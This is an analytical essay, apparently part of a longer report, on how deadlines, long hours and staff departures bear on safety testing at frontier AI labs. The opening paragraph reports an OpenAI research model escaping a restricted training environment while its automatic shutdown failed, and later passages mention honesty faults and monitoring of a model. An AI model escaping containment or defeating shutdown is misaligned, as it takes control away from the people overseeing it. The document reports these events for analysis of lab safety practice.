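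OpenAI stopped some work that month, again after an incident. On 20 September one of its research models escaped a restricted training environment. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. On 25 September OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models until it had confirmed its repairs and tested them by attacking the system again. It abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned a new one.

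The suspension was still in force on 5 October, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Three weeks later SecureBio was testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released that model on 17 November, and its launch material compared it with models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had by then replaced Fable 5.1 (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026)). Each company had therefore released a new flagship within eleven weeks of its last one, and OpenAI would have released two if it had not cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

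## Long hours and tight schedules: what measured studies show

Staff at the leading AI labs describe working 70, 80 or even 100 hours a week. None of the published accounts compares those hours with faults in a model or gaps in its testing, so they can't show what long weeks do to the work. The measured evidence comes instead from software companies, experiments on students, and munitions factories in the First World War.

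### The hours people report

The Wall Street Journal article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) described researchers and executives who worked 80 to 100 hours a week. A 100-hour week means more than 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the newspaper that "everyone is working all the time" (quoted in PYMNTS, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*).

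In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic said that a major push could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and went in at weekends to catch up or check that nothing had broken. The same person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, outside busy periods. 凤凰网's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, explains that a "sprint" in the technology industry is normally a few weeks of extra hours before a launch, but at the big AI companies it can turn into lasting overwork.

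These figures are people's own estimates, several of them given anonymously. They are unlikely to be typical of all lab staff. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) noted that such hours seemed limited to a small group of sought-after experts, some of whom earned millions. But the accounts agree with one another, and with the 60-hour weeks an engineer described at Google DeepMind and the punishing hours reported at xAI.

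Many of the researchers told the Journal that they worked these hours by choice. Sewak said that people have good ideas, know they are competing against time and don't want to leave an idea unexplored. Some Meta staff, however, told the BBC that the company had "drafted" them onto AI projects with little warning, and a former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit.

Researchers who choose to work long hours can still be responding to pressure. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Burning out* that the best researchers feel they must do the extra work or fall behind. A researcher who goes home at six falls behind colleagues who stay, but if everyone stays, nobody gains an advantage. Steven Adler made the same argument about labs and safety.

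Lambert also reported that as he became more burnt out, his writing got worse and he became worse at spotting technical dead ends. He thought that overwork pushes people towards narrower and less creative approaches. This is one man's impression of himself, but it suggests an effect that would be hard to detect from outside, because a tired researcher may still run every planned experiment and fail to notice that one of them was pointless.

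### Seven weeks to build Codex

Calvin French-Owen's account of OpenAI is the best-known defence of long hours and tight schedules. French-Owen, a cofounder of the data company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and published an essay about his time there in July 2025, after leaving. His team built Codex in seven weeks, from the first line of code to the launch. He called the launch a highlight of his career and said the work was the "hardest I've worked in nearly a decade", as quoted by Gizmodo. By his account, he worked until eleven or midnight most nights and through most weekends, with a newborn at home.

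Codex worked and people used it, so a small, experienced team can produce something good quickly. But the team built the product around a model derived from o3, which OpenAI had already trained, so it did not have to fit pre-training into those seven weeks. The sprint also had an end, unlike the endless ones that staff described to the BBC. Accounts of successful sprints are also easier to find, because people seldom write fondly about sprints that produced nothing.

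### Austin's developers and the shortcut nobody sees

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School studied the choice between taking a shortcut and missing a deadline, which arises in many hurried projects. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) retells his example of a team that had to install software in a new factory by a deadline. The team was running late, so it took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, by which time its own part in the failure would be less obvious. It met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

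*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models deadline pressure as a game between two developers who report to the same manager. Each gets a deadline that, with probability *p*, is impossible to meet without a shortcut. A developer with an impossible deadline can admit to being late or take a shortcut that the manager won't notice. Admitting it carries a career penalty, *C*, if the other developer appears to be on time. Taking a shortcut carries a smaller penalty, *Q*, which reflects the harm bad software does to the company's reputation and the developer's own concern for quality.

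Suppose *C* is 4, *Q* is 2, and the other developer is honest. If 20% of deadlines are impossible, the other developer will probably be on time, so honesty has an expected loss of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The shortcut is better because its loss is 2. If 80% of deadlines are impossible, the other developer will probably be late too, so the expected loss from honesty falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Honesty is the better choice when *p*, the share of impossible deadlines, is above 1 − *Q*/*C*, which is 50% here.

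Austin concluded that very aggressive deadlines can remove shortcuts, because people don't look bad for being late when nearly everyone is. Adding a little slack, as most managers would, may leave deadlines realistic enough that the few people who miss them do look bad.

The result holds only if the other developer is honest. If the other developer always takes the shortcut, and so always seems punctual, an honest developer looks bad every time, however harsh the deadlines are. So a team in which everyone takes shortcuts can stay that way. Austin assumed that developers would settle on honesty when it was better for both of them.

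In *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested the model on students at a German university, using the penalties in the example above. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between abstract options for money. In the second, 124 students did small web-programming tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline | Honest when the deadline was impossible | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
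|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choice | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Abstract choice | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Abstract choice | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| Abstract choice | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 60% | 36% |

The results support Austin, as Basten and colleagues concluded, because students facing an impossible deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common. But a manager cares about the total number of shortcuts. In the programming experiment, that total rose from 26% to 36% of tasks as the deadlines got harsher, because far more tasks had impossible deadlines. The increase in honesty in that experiment is also uncertain. It was statistically significant when the researchers counted every decision separately, but not when they compared pairs of students who had influenced each other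 over eleven rounds.

Austin's model fits some lab work better than it fits a launch. An evaluator who has to finish a report by Friday might read twenty transcripts instead of two hundred, and no manager would know. A flaw like the revealing variable name in one of GPT-6 Astra's tests would then stay in the results. If the lab treats late reports as normal, the evaluator has less reason to hide the problem.

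A public launch date is different because the people in charge usually know about the shortcut, as OpenAI's executives did with GPT-4o. A company also can't easily make public delays acceptable by having them often, because investors and customers react to each one, as Google found with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Musk may have come closest, because he announces optimistic dates so often that few people are surprised when he misses one, but former xAI staff still described code going live without review.

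Austin advised managers to keep the date they use to motivate people separate from the date they use for planning, which also works well for AI labs. A lab can give its engineers an ambitious internal target and tell the public nothing until the tests are done. Meta did roughly this with Behemoth. It never publicly promised a date, so it could abandon the model with less embarrassment than Google suffered over Gemini 3.5 Pro.

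### Schedule pressure in real software projects

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, tested managers' common assumption that some pressure helps but too much hurts, using 66 projects at a technology company with annual revenue of $25 billion. They expected project time and effort to fall as pressure rose, then rise again when the pressure became excessive. They found this pattern for budget pressure but, to their surprise, not for schedule pressure. Projects with tighter schedules were faster across the range they observed.

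Nan and Harter controlled for the size and complexity of each project, so the finding doesn't just reflect easy projects getting short deadlines. But their earlier study with Thomas, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (2003), did find the expected curve for schedules, in which too much time pressure made projects slower. The two results leave it unclear how much pressure is too much, or whether most companies ever reach that point.

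In a larger review, *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) at the University of Oulu in Finland examined more than 5,000 sources and kept 102 papers. They then compared the experiments and company records that had measured results with a statistical test. Seven results showed people working more efficiently under time pressure, two showed a benefit that disappeared when the pressure became too great, and two showed a loss. Nine results pointed to worse quality and three to better quality. Two of those three were very weak statistically, and the third was a simple correlation that did not account for other differences between projects.

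People under time pressure usually work faster but do worse work. The harm varies a lot between studies. In one study of distributed software projects, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least. Another found no significant difference in defects between hurried projects and others. In a third, of 530 projects, schedule pressure raised costs and lowered customer satisfaction.

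Testing suffers more often than other stages because it comes last. Kuutila and colleagues explain that every earlier delay leaves testers less time before the release. Hurried work in earlier stages also produces more faults for them to find. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, lack of time was the obstacle they named most often. Safety testers at a frontier lab are in the same position when post-training finishes late.

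Haste also harms some kinds of work more than others. At a telecommunications company, time pressure was the root cause of about 40% of all defects, including 70% of faults in algorithms but only 17% of missing or wrong functions. This is worrying for model training, which depends heavily on algorithmic code. A mistake in how the code weights its training data is harder to notice than a missing button, because the model may run normally and be only slightly worse than it should have been.

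One experiment in the review is more encouraging for red-teaming. Mäntylä and a colleague had 130 students test software by hand, some with much less time than others. The hurried students each found fewer defects, but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, though removing duplicates would take extra work. A lab with a week available for testing might therefore benefit from hiring many outside testers. This works for faults that one person can find quickly, but probably not for abilities like those that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

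The evidence is also mixed on whether deadlines discourage people from reporting bad news. In one experiment in the review, people under time pressure were more willing to report problems, and in another they were less inclined to continue with a failing project. But a 19-month study of an internet start-up found the reverse. Its managers created a sense of emergency to speed up decisions, which worked at first. Later they ignored valid objections because they valued a fast decision over a right one. The company grew from four students to a value of $125 million, then went bankrupt. Short deadlines may focus people on problems, while constant urgency may teach them not to raise any.

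That difference in time scale may also explain why most of the measured studies find that pressure saves effort, while most of the models that companies use to estimate costs assume that it adds effort. The cost models include later repairs, which the studies often miss because they stop when the task or project ends. A lab that releases flagship AI models in quick succession will do many of those repairs while it is building the next one, so saving effort on one launch can delay another.

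These findings apply best to the ordinary software that labs use to run training, evaluations and safety filters. They are of little use for understanding pre-training, where the pace depends in large part on the number of chips. Many of the experiments also used students working for an hour or two. Journals prefer striking results, so studies that found no effect of time pressure may have gone unpublished.

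### How much a longer week produces

Schedule pressure and long hours often occur together, but a team can have an impossible deadline and still work normal hours. The classic data on hours come from Britain in 1916, when munitions workers worked very long weeks to meet the army's demand for shells. A government committee sent investigators into the factories to find out whether the extra hours produced more shells.

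Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed their figures with modern statistics. He used 122 weekly records of hours and output for about 200 workers, most of them women. The records suited the question because most of the workers were on piece rates, so the factories had counted what they made. The law had also banned the informal limits on output that workers often observed in peacetime.

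Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added steadily less, until output stopped rising at about 63 hours. The 14 hours between 49 and 63 therefore added only about as much output as seven of the first 49. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour one.

Losing Sunday as a day off lowered output by about 10%, even when total weekly hours were the same. Pencavel calculated that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, although the second schedule took 22 more hours. His later study, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), examined whether a long week also lowers output in the weeks after it. He reasoned that workers who don't recover start the next week tired.

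If the same curve applied to AI researchers, the 60-hour week Brin recommended would be close to the point of greatest output, though the last hours would add very little. Weeks of 90 or 100 hours would be far beyond that point, and they are also beyond Pencavel's data, which stop at 72.5 hours.

There are good reasons not to apply the curve directly to AI researchers. A munitions worker repeated one operation on a machine, whereas a researcher may spend part of a long day waiting for a training run or talking to colleagues, and can find the work absorbing. The value of a researcher's week may also depend on a single good idea, which can't be measured by counting output. On the other hand, Pencavel's figures probably understate fatigue, because they exclude workers who fell ill, and the war motivated those who remained. Fatigue can also do more than reduce a researcher's output, because a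 single mistake can affect a whole model.

The finding about rest days seems the safest to apply to AI labs, since it concerns recovery rather than any particular task. The exact thresholds of 49 and 63 hours are the least likely to transfer. A lab could test those thresholds by comparing the hours its staff worked with its error rates, failed runs and late corrections. It already has most of those records.

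Newer research suggests that AI tools alone will not shorten the working week. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley followed workers at an American technology company for eight months. According to TechSpot, they found that employees who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later into the day, and had to spend time checking its output. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reported that ActivTrak, which sells staff-monitoring software, analysed 9,140 office workers and found that those who used AI had longer working days, in some cases by up to 90 minutes.

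ActivTrak measured the time between a person's first and last activity, including breaks, and busy people may be quicker to take up AI. The Berkeley study is better evidence because it followed the same company over time. Neither study was about people who train frontier models, but both give reason to doubt that a lab can relieve its staff by automating their work, because managers and workers tend to fill the time they save.

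### What the Columbia investigators could establish

Averages from other workplaces can't settle whether pressure affected a particular decision. An investigation with full access can get much closer, as the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia showed. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February the damaged wing failed as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

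The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members and a staff of more than 120. It read over 30,000 documents, held more than 200 formal interviews and published its main report that August. The Board could read NASA's internal emails and meeting records, and it treated the organisation's habits as a cause of the accident, along with the foam.

It found that NASA had committed itself to launching Node 2, the module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. To meet that date, NASA had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the day.

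The Board also found that managers had treated an earlier foam strike less seriously than NASA's past practice. Foam had damaged another shuttle's booster in October 2002. NASA had classed previous foam losses from the same part of the tank as anomalies that needed formal attention, but this time managers chose a lesser category and asked for a study. The study's due date then slipped until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. Emails showed that a senior manager was worried about how the foam might affect the schedule of later flights.

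The dispute over OpenAI's agents lacks this sort of evidence. The Board could compare what managers knew on a given day with what they decided and what they wrote to each other about the reasons. Interviews alone would have been less useful, because senior managers tended to deny that the date put undue pressure on anyone, while people below them described feeling that pressure.

The Board concluded that the launch date had influenced many decisions in the months before the accident, but said only that it might have affected how managers handled the foam. It did not claim that they would have ordered the pictures if Node 2 had been due a year later. NASA had also grown used to foam strikes that did no serious harm, which could have led managers to the same decisions on a relaxed schedule.

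An AI lab's chat messages, test logs and code changes already carry dates and names, which would make an investigation easier. Engineers used Columbia's wreckage to trace the accident to a hole in one wing, but a model's bad behaviour may come from thousands of small choices in training, which would be harder to trace. An inquiry would work best on an event like the breach at Hugging Face, where there were specific alerts and people who decided to continue.

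### A model of the race

The Board took NASA's date as given and examined how it affected decisions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, examines why rivals would accept such risks. It describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance that its AI does no harm. A team that wins with a safety of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, in which every team loses everything.

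In the model, how much safety a team will give up depends on its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. Enmity runs from zero, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, to one, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is the range of possible capability. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams instead of two, it is 75%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. The same happens if *μ* is large enough, because capability then decides the race and a team gains too little by cutting safety.

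The paper's most surprising result is that disaster becomes more likely when each team learns its own capability. A team that knows it is weak can only hope to win by taking risks, and a stronger team has to guard against that. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

The model supports Adler's argument that careless labs put pressure on careful ones. In the model, that pressure depends on how close the rivals are and how much they dislike losing to each other. Both conditions have varied in practice. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra when Anthropic was about to release its own flagship, which would be hard to explain if each company saw the other's success as a catastrophe.

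But the model assumes the point most in dispute, that safety measures always slow a lab down. Some do, including the pauses OpenAI ordered after the breach. Others improve the product, such as work on the honesty faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The model also has a single race with one winner, while real labs release new AI systems every few months, overtake each other and can repair some mistakes. Labs in the model can't buy more chips, and governments can't step in. Its percentages therefore illustrate the argument and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

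The paper's warning about information is harder to apply than it looks. Labs can learn a good deal about each other's capability from public benchmarks and rankings, which in the model makes matters worse, but much less about how carefully their rivals test. The model also leaves out teams that could check each other's safety and agree to slow down together. A lab that could verify its rivals' precautions would have less reason to cut its own.

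## How much staff departures reveal about a lab

Critics often use resignations to judge how carefully a lab tests its models, because anyone can see who has left, while rivals and regulators usually can't see the testing. How well this works depends on how many people would have left anyway and on whether those who leave explain what they saw.

### How many people leave

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It counted how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with their employer two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The last column of the table converts the results into a yearly rate, assuming the same share left each year.

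| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

LinkedIn estimated from its members' profiles that yearly turnover in the technology industry was 13.2% in 2017, the highest of any industry it examined. Anthropic and DeepMind kept their staff slightly better than the technology industry as a whole, and OpenAI and Meta somewhat worse. The comparison is a little unfair to all four because it sets recent recruits against a whole industry, and people are more likely to leave in their first years in a job.

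The figures have other flaws. Fortune (2025) described the group differently, as people hired over the last two years. Neither article separates resignations from layoffs. Meta laid off about 21,000 people in late 2022 and 2023, which probably lowered its score.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one it lost, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. At DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in summer 2026. SignalFire's 2025 ratios for engineers, as summarised by OODA Loop, were much closer together: 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. The two firms probably counted different jobs, and SignalFire's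 Google figure covers the whole company, not only DeepMind.

These ratios depend on hiring as much as on departures. A lab that hires 600 researchers and loses 100 has a ratio of 6. If it hires 200 the next year and loses 100 again, its ratio falls to 2, although the number of departures is the same. DeepMind's falling ratio is therefore compatible with Google's statement that attrition among its AI staff went down in early 2026.

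Zeki's growth figures, combined with the hiring ratios, give a rough estimate of departures. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. At those rates, for every 100 researchers at the start of a year, OpenAI would have lost about 21 and Anthropic about 7. These estimates are inexact because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they are fairly close to SignalFire's.

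Ordinary turnover at these rates can produce losses that look dramatic. According to Zeki, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. That is about 11% a year since the paper came out in 2021.

### The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, said that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained after a steady exodus during the year (Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*). By his estimate, the group lost about 14 people, far more than the three or four that a group of 30 would lose in eight months at a normal yearly turnover of 13% to 20%.

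Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left OpenAI, but he thought they were "individually giving up" as the company moved towards products. He suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to general intelligence and not ready for it. He also complained that OpenAI discouraged research on the risks of such systems and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. He did not tell Fortune that anyone had cut a test short.

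OpenAI had also dissolved the Superalignment team in May, after Jan Leike resigned, and people often leave when a company closes their team. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams and continued similar work. Kokotajlo's count is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models. The count is good evidence that long-term safety research had lost its standing at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of how the company tested GPT-4o.

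### Reasons for leaving

| Stated or reported reason | Example | Connection with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Feared them in future but had not seen any |
| Health or exhaustion | Lilian Weng, Thinking Machines | None stated |
| Pay and share listings | Researchers leaving Google DeepMind | None stated |
| Politics | Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | None, since he left over a military contract |
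| A new company | David Silver, who left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence | None stated |
| Dismissal | Three safety researchers at OpenAI | None alleged, and the reasons are in dispute |

The categories overlap, and people may have several reasons for leaving but mention only one. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published a month after Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google, found that researchers also cared about computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to choose their technical approach. Some wanted to earn as much as possible before AI systems could do more of their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reportedly worried that new recruits were coming for the money.

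Where people go next also helps show why they left. Zeki found that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who mainly wanted to escape deadlines would be unlikely to choose any of them. DeepMind's staff had other complaints, including a tougher review of what they could publish. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. Competition had changed their jobs, and that is a good reason to leave even a lab that skips no tests.

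Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, is a useful comparison because it had hardly any launches to rush. By January 2026 it had raised about $2 billion and released one product, a tool for customising existing models, in a limited trial. Even so, cofounder Andrew Tulloch had gone to Meta, and that month cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early team member.

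In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) quote a former OpenAI researcher who said that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, and Kahn and Goldman suggested that the start-up may also have had trouble getting enough chips. Some staff may even have missed the faster pace of releases at the big labs. Weng, another cofounder, later left because the role was taking a toll on her health, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

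Accounts also differed on whether Zoph had resigned. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed him for unethical conduct. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that Zoph had told Murati he was thinking of leaving, that Murati then fired him, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. An outsider could only have guessed whether Zoph left in protest, left for a better offer or was dismissed.

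### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a post that had drawn more than 115 million views by the next day. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

Coxon's main concern was that AI could kill everyone, and schedules were only indirectly related to it. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected that it might, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Steven Adler had made a similar prediction in 2025. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the labs' safety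 work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. His willingness to give up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but it doesn't mean he knew more about the company's testing.

Two senior colleagues agreed with much of what Coxon wrote but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Because people with similar fears can leave or stay, Coxon's exit is better evidence of how he weighed his options than of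 any decision at Anthropic.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety and that the problem was "not about one particular company". If he is right, his departure is evidence about the industry and doesn't help distinguish careful labs from careless ones.

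### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a departure should change an outsider's view of a lab. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain lab is cutting corners. Several well-known researchers then leave within a month. If such a cluster of exits occurs at 50% of labs that cut corners and 30% of labs that don't, the new probability is

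(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.15 / 0.36 ≈ 42%.

Now suppose that, instead of the cluster, one former employee publishes a signed account that names the test the lab dropped and the date it was trying to meet. Such accounts are rare. Perhaps 20% of labs that cut corners would produce one, and 2% of labs that don't, through error or malice. The probability then rises from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.074 ≈ 81%.

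The signed account is stronger evidence than the cluster of exits because it is ten times as likely at a lab that cuts corners as at one that doesn't, while the cluster is only about 1.7 times as likely. If clusters are just as common at labs without shortcuts, as the Thinking Machines case might suggest, that ratio is 1 and the cluster leaves the estimate at 30%.

An outsider can easily count the same evidence several times, because departures are not always independent. Five friends who leave to found a company together have made one decision, and a researcher who follows an admired boss to a rival adds little to what the boss's exit already showed. Treating five linked exits as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.7, would raise the estimate to about 85%.

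Silence is weak evidence that a lab did not cut corners. If nobody publishes a signed account, the estimated probability that the lab cut corners falls only from 30% to 26%, because most labs that did so would not have prompted one either.

### What makes an account informative

How much a departure reveals depends heavily on the leaver's job. Someone who ran the safety tests knows which ones the lab finished, whereas a pre-training researcher may know little more about them than an outsider. David Robinson's work on OpenAI's safety reports gave him a wide view of its launches. In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the editor of Talking Points Memo also trusted him because he came from outside Silicon Valley and was sceptical of catastrophic risk when he joined. But the editor suspected that anyone who works somewhere for three years takes on some of its assumptions.

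An account also needs details that someone can check. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) reported that he did not say why he was leaving and referred only vaguely to the company. Someone leaving a careful lab would be about as likely to write such a letter as someone leaving a careless one. Kokotajlo was more specific when he told The New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but someone could at least use records to prove or disprove such a claim. Internal documents are better evidence still, as the Columbia inquiry showed.

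The timing of a resignation can give the wrong idea of why someone left. A resignation in the week of a disputed launch can look like a protest when the person was only waiting for a bonus or for shares to vest. Someone who objected to a launch in May may stay until August for the same reasons.

Agreement among departing staff is valuable if they worked separately and describe the same event. Coxon and Benton agree about competition, but Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more, and both described a general danger rather than a specific event. If two evaluators independently named the same dropped test, that would be much better evidence than twenty people's fears that labs might drop one.

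### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it was removing the harsher ones. That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin, but accepted that the agreements might explain why.

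Such terms make silence even less informative. In the worked example, suppose they cut the chance of a signed account from 20% to 5% at a lab that takes shortcuts. If no account appears, the outsider's estimate falls only from 30% to 29%.

Shares can affect what former staff say even when no agreement bars them from criticizing the company. Those who still hold shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value, a risk that those who have sold no longer face. According to the Chinese article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* on 凤凰网, online commenters responded to Robinson's resignation by demanding that everyone who leaves an AI company over conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Others suspected a publicity stunt before OpenAI's share offering. Defenders replied that people without money don't dare to speak. Disclosure would help readers judge the motives of people who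 leave, but those motives matter less when a claim is specific enough to check.

If the most worried people leave a lab first, the remaining staff will seem calmer, although the lab hasn't become any safer. Some people stay because their visa depends on their employer or because they have no better offer. Many worried staff also stay and say so. More than 1,300 staff of frontier labs signed the Pacing the Frontier letter in July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, among them. Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it, so its staff took little risk by signing, and the letter can't show which labs were cutting corners.

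### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before the news, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

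The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to The Information.

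OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not specify what the three had done or link the dismissals to METR.

Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that the type of information was crucial. Giving an invited investigator one more transcript than allowed is very different from revealing how to train the company's best model. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell which of these is closer to what happened.

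None of the three alleged that OpenAI had dropped a test to meet a date, so their dismissal is not direct evidence of a shortcut, but it may make future evidence harder to get. Wang warned those still at OpenAI that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next". The letter also expressed the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside groups that will assess its work from inside the company. The effect on staff is harder to check because there is no way to count complaints that people decide not to make.

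### Do departures cause decline or follow it?

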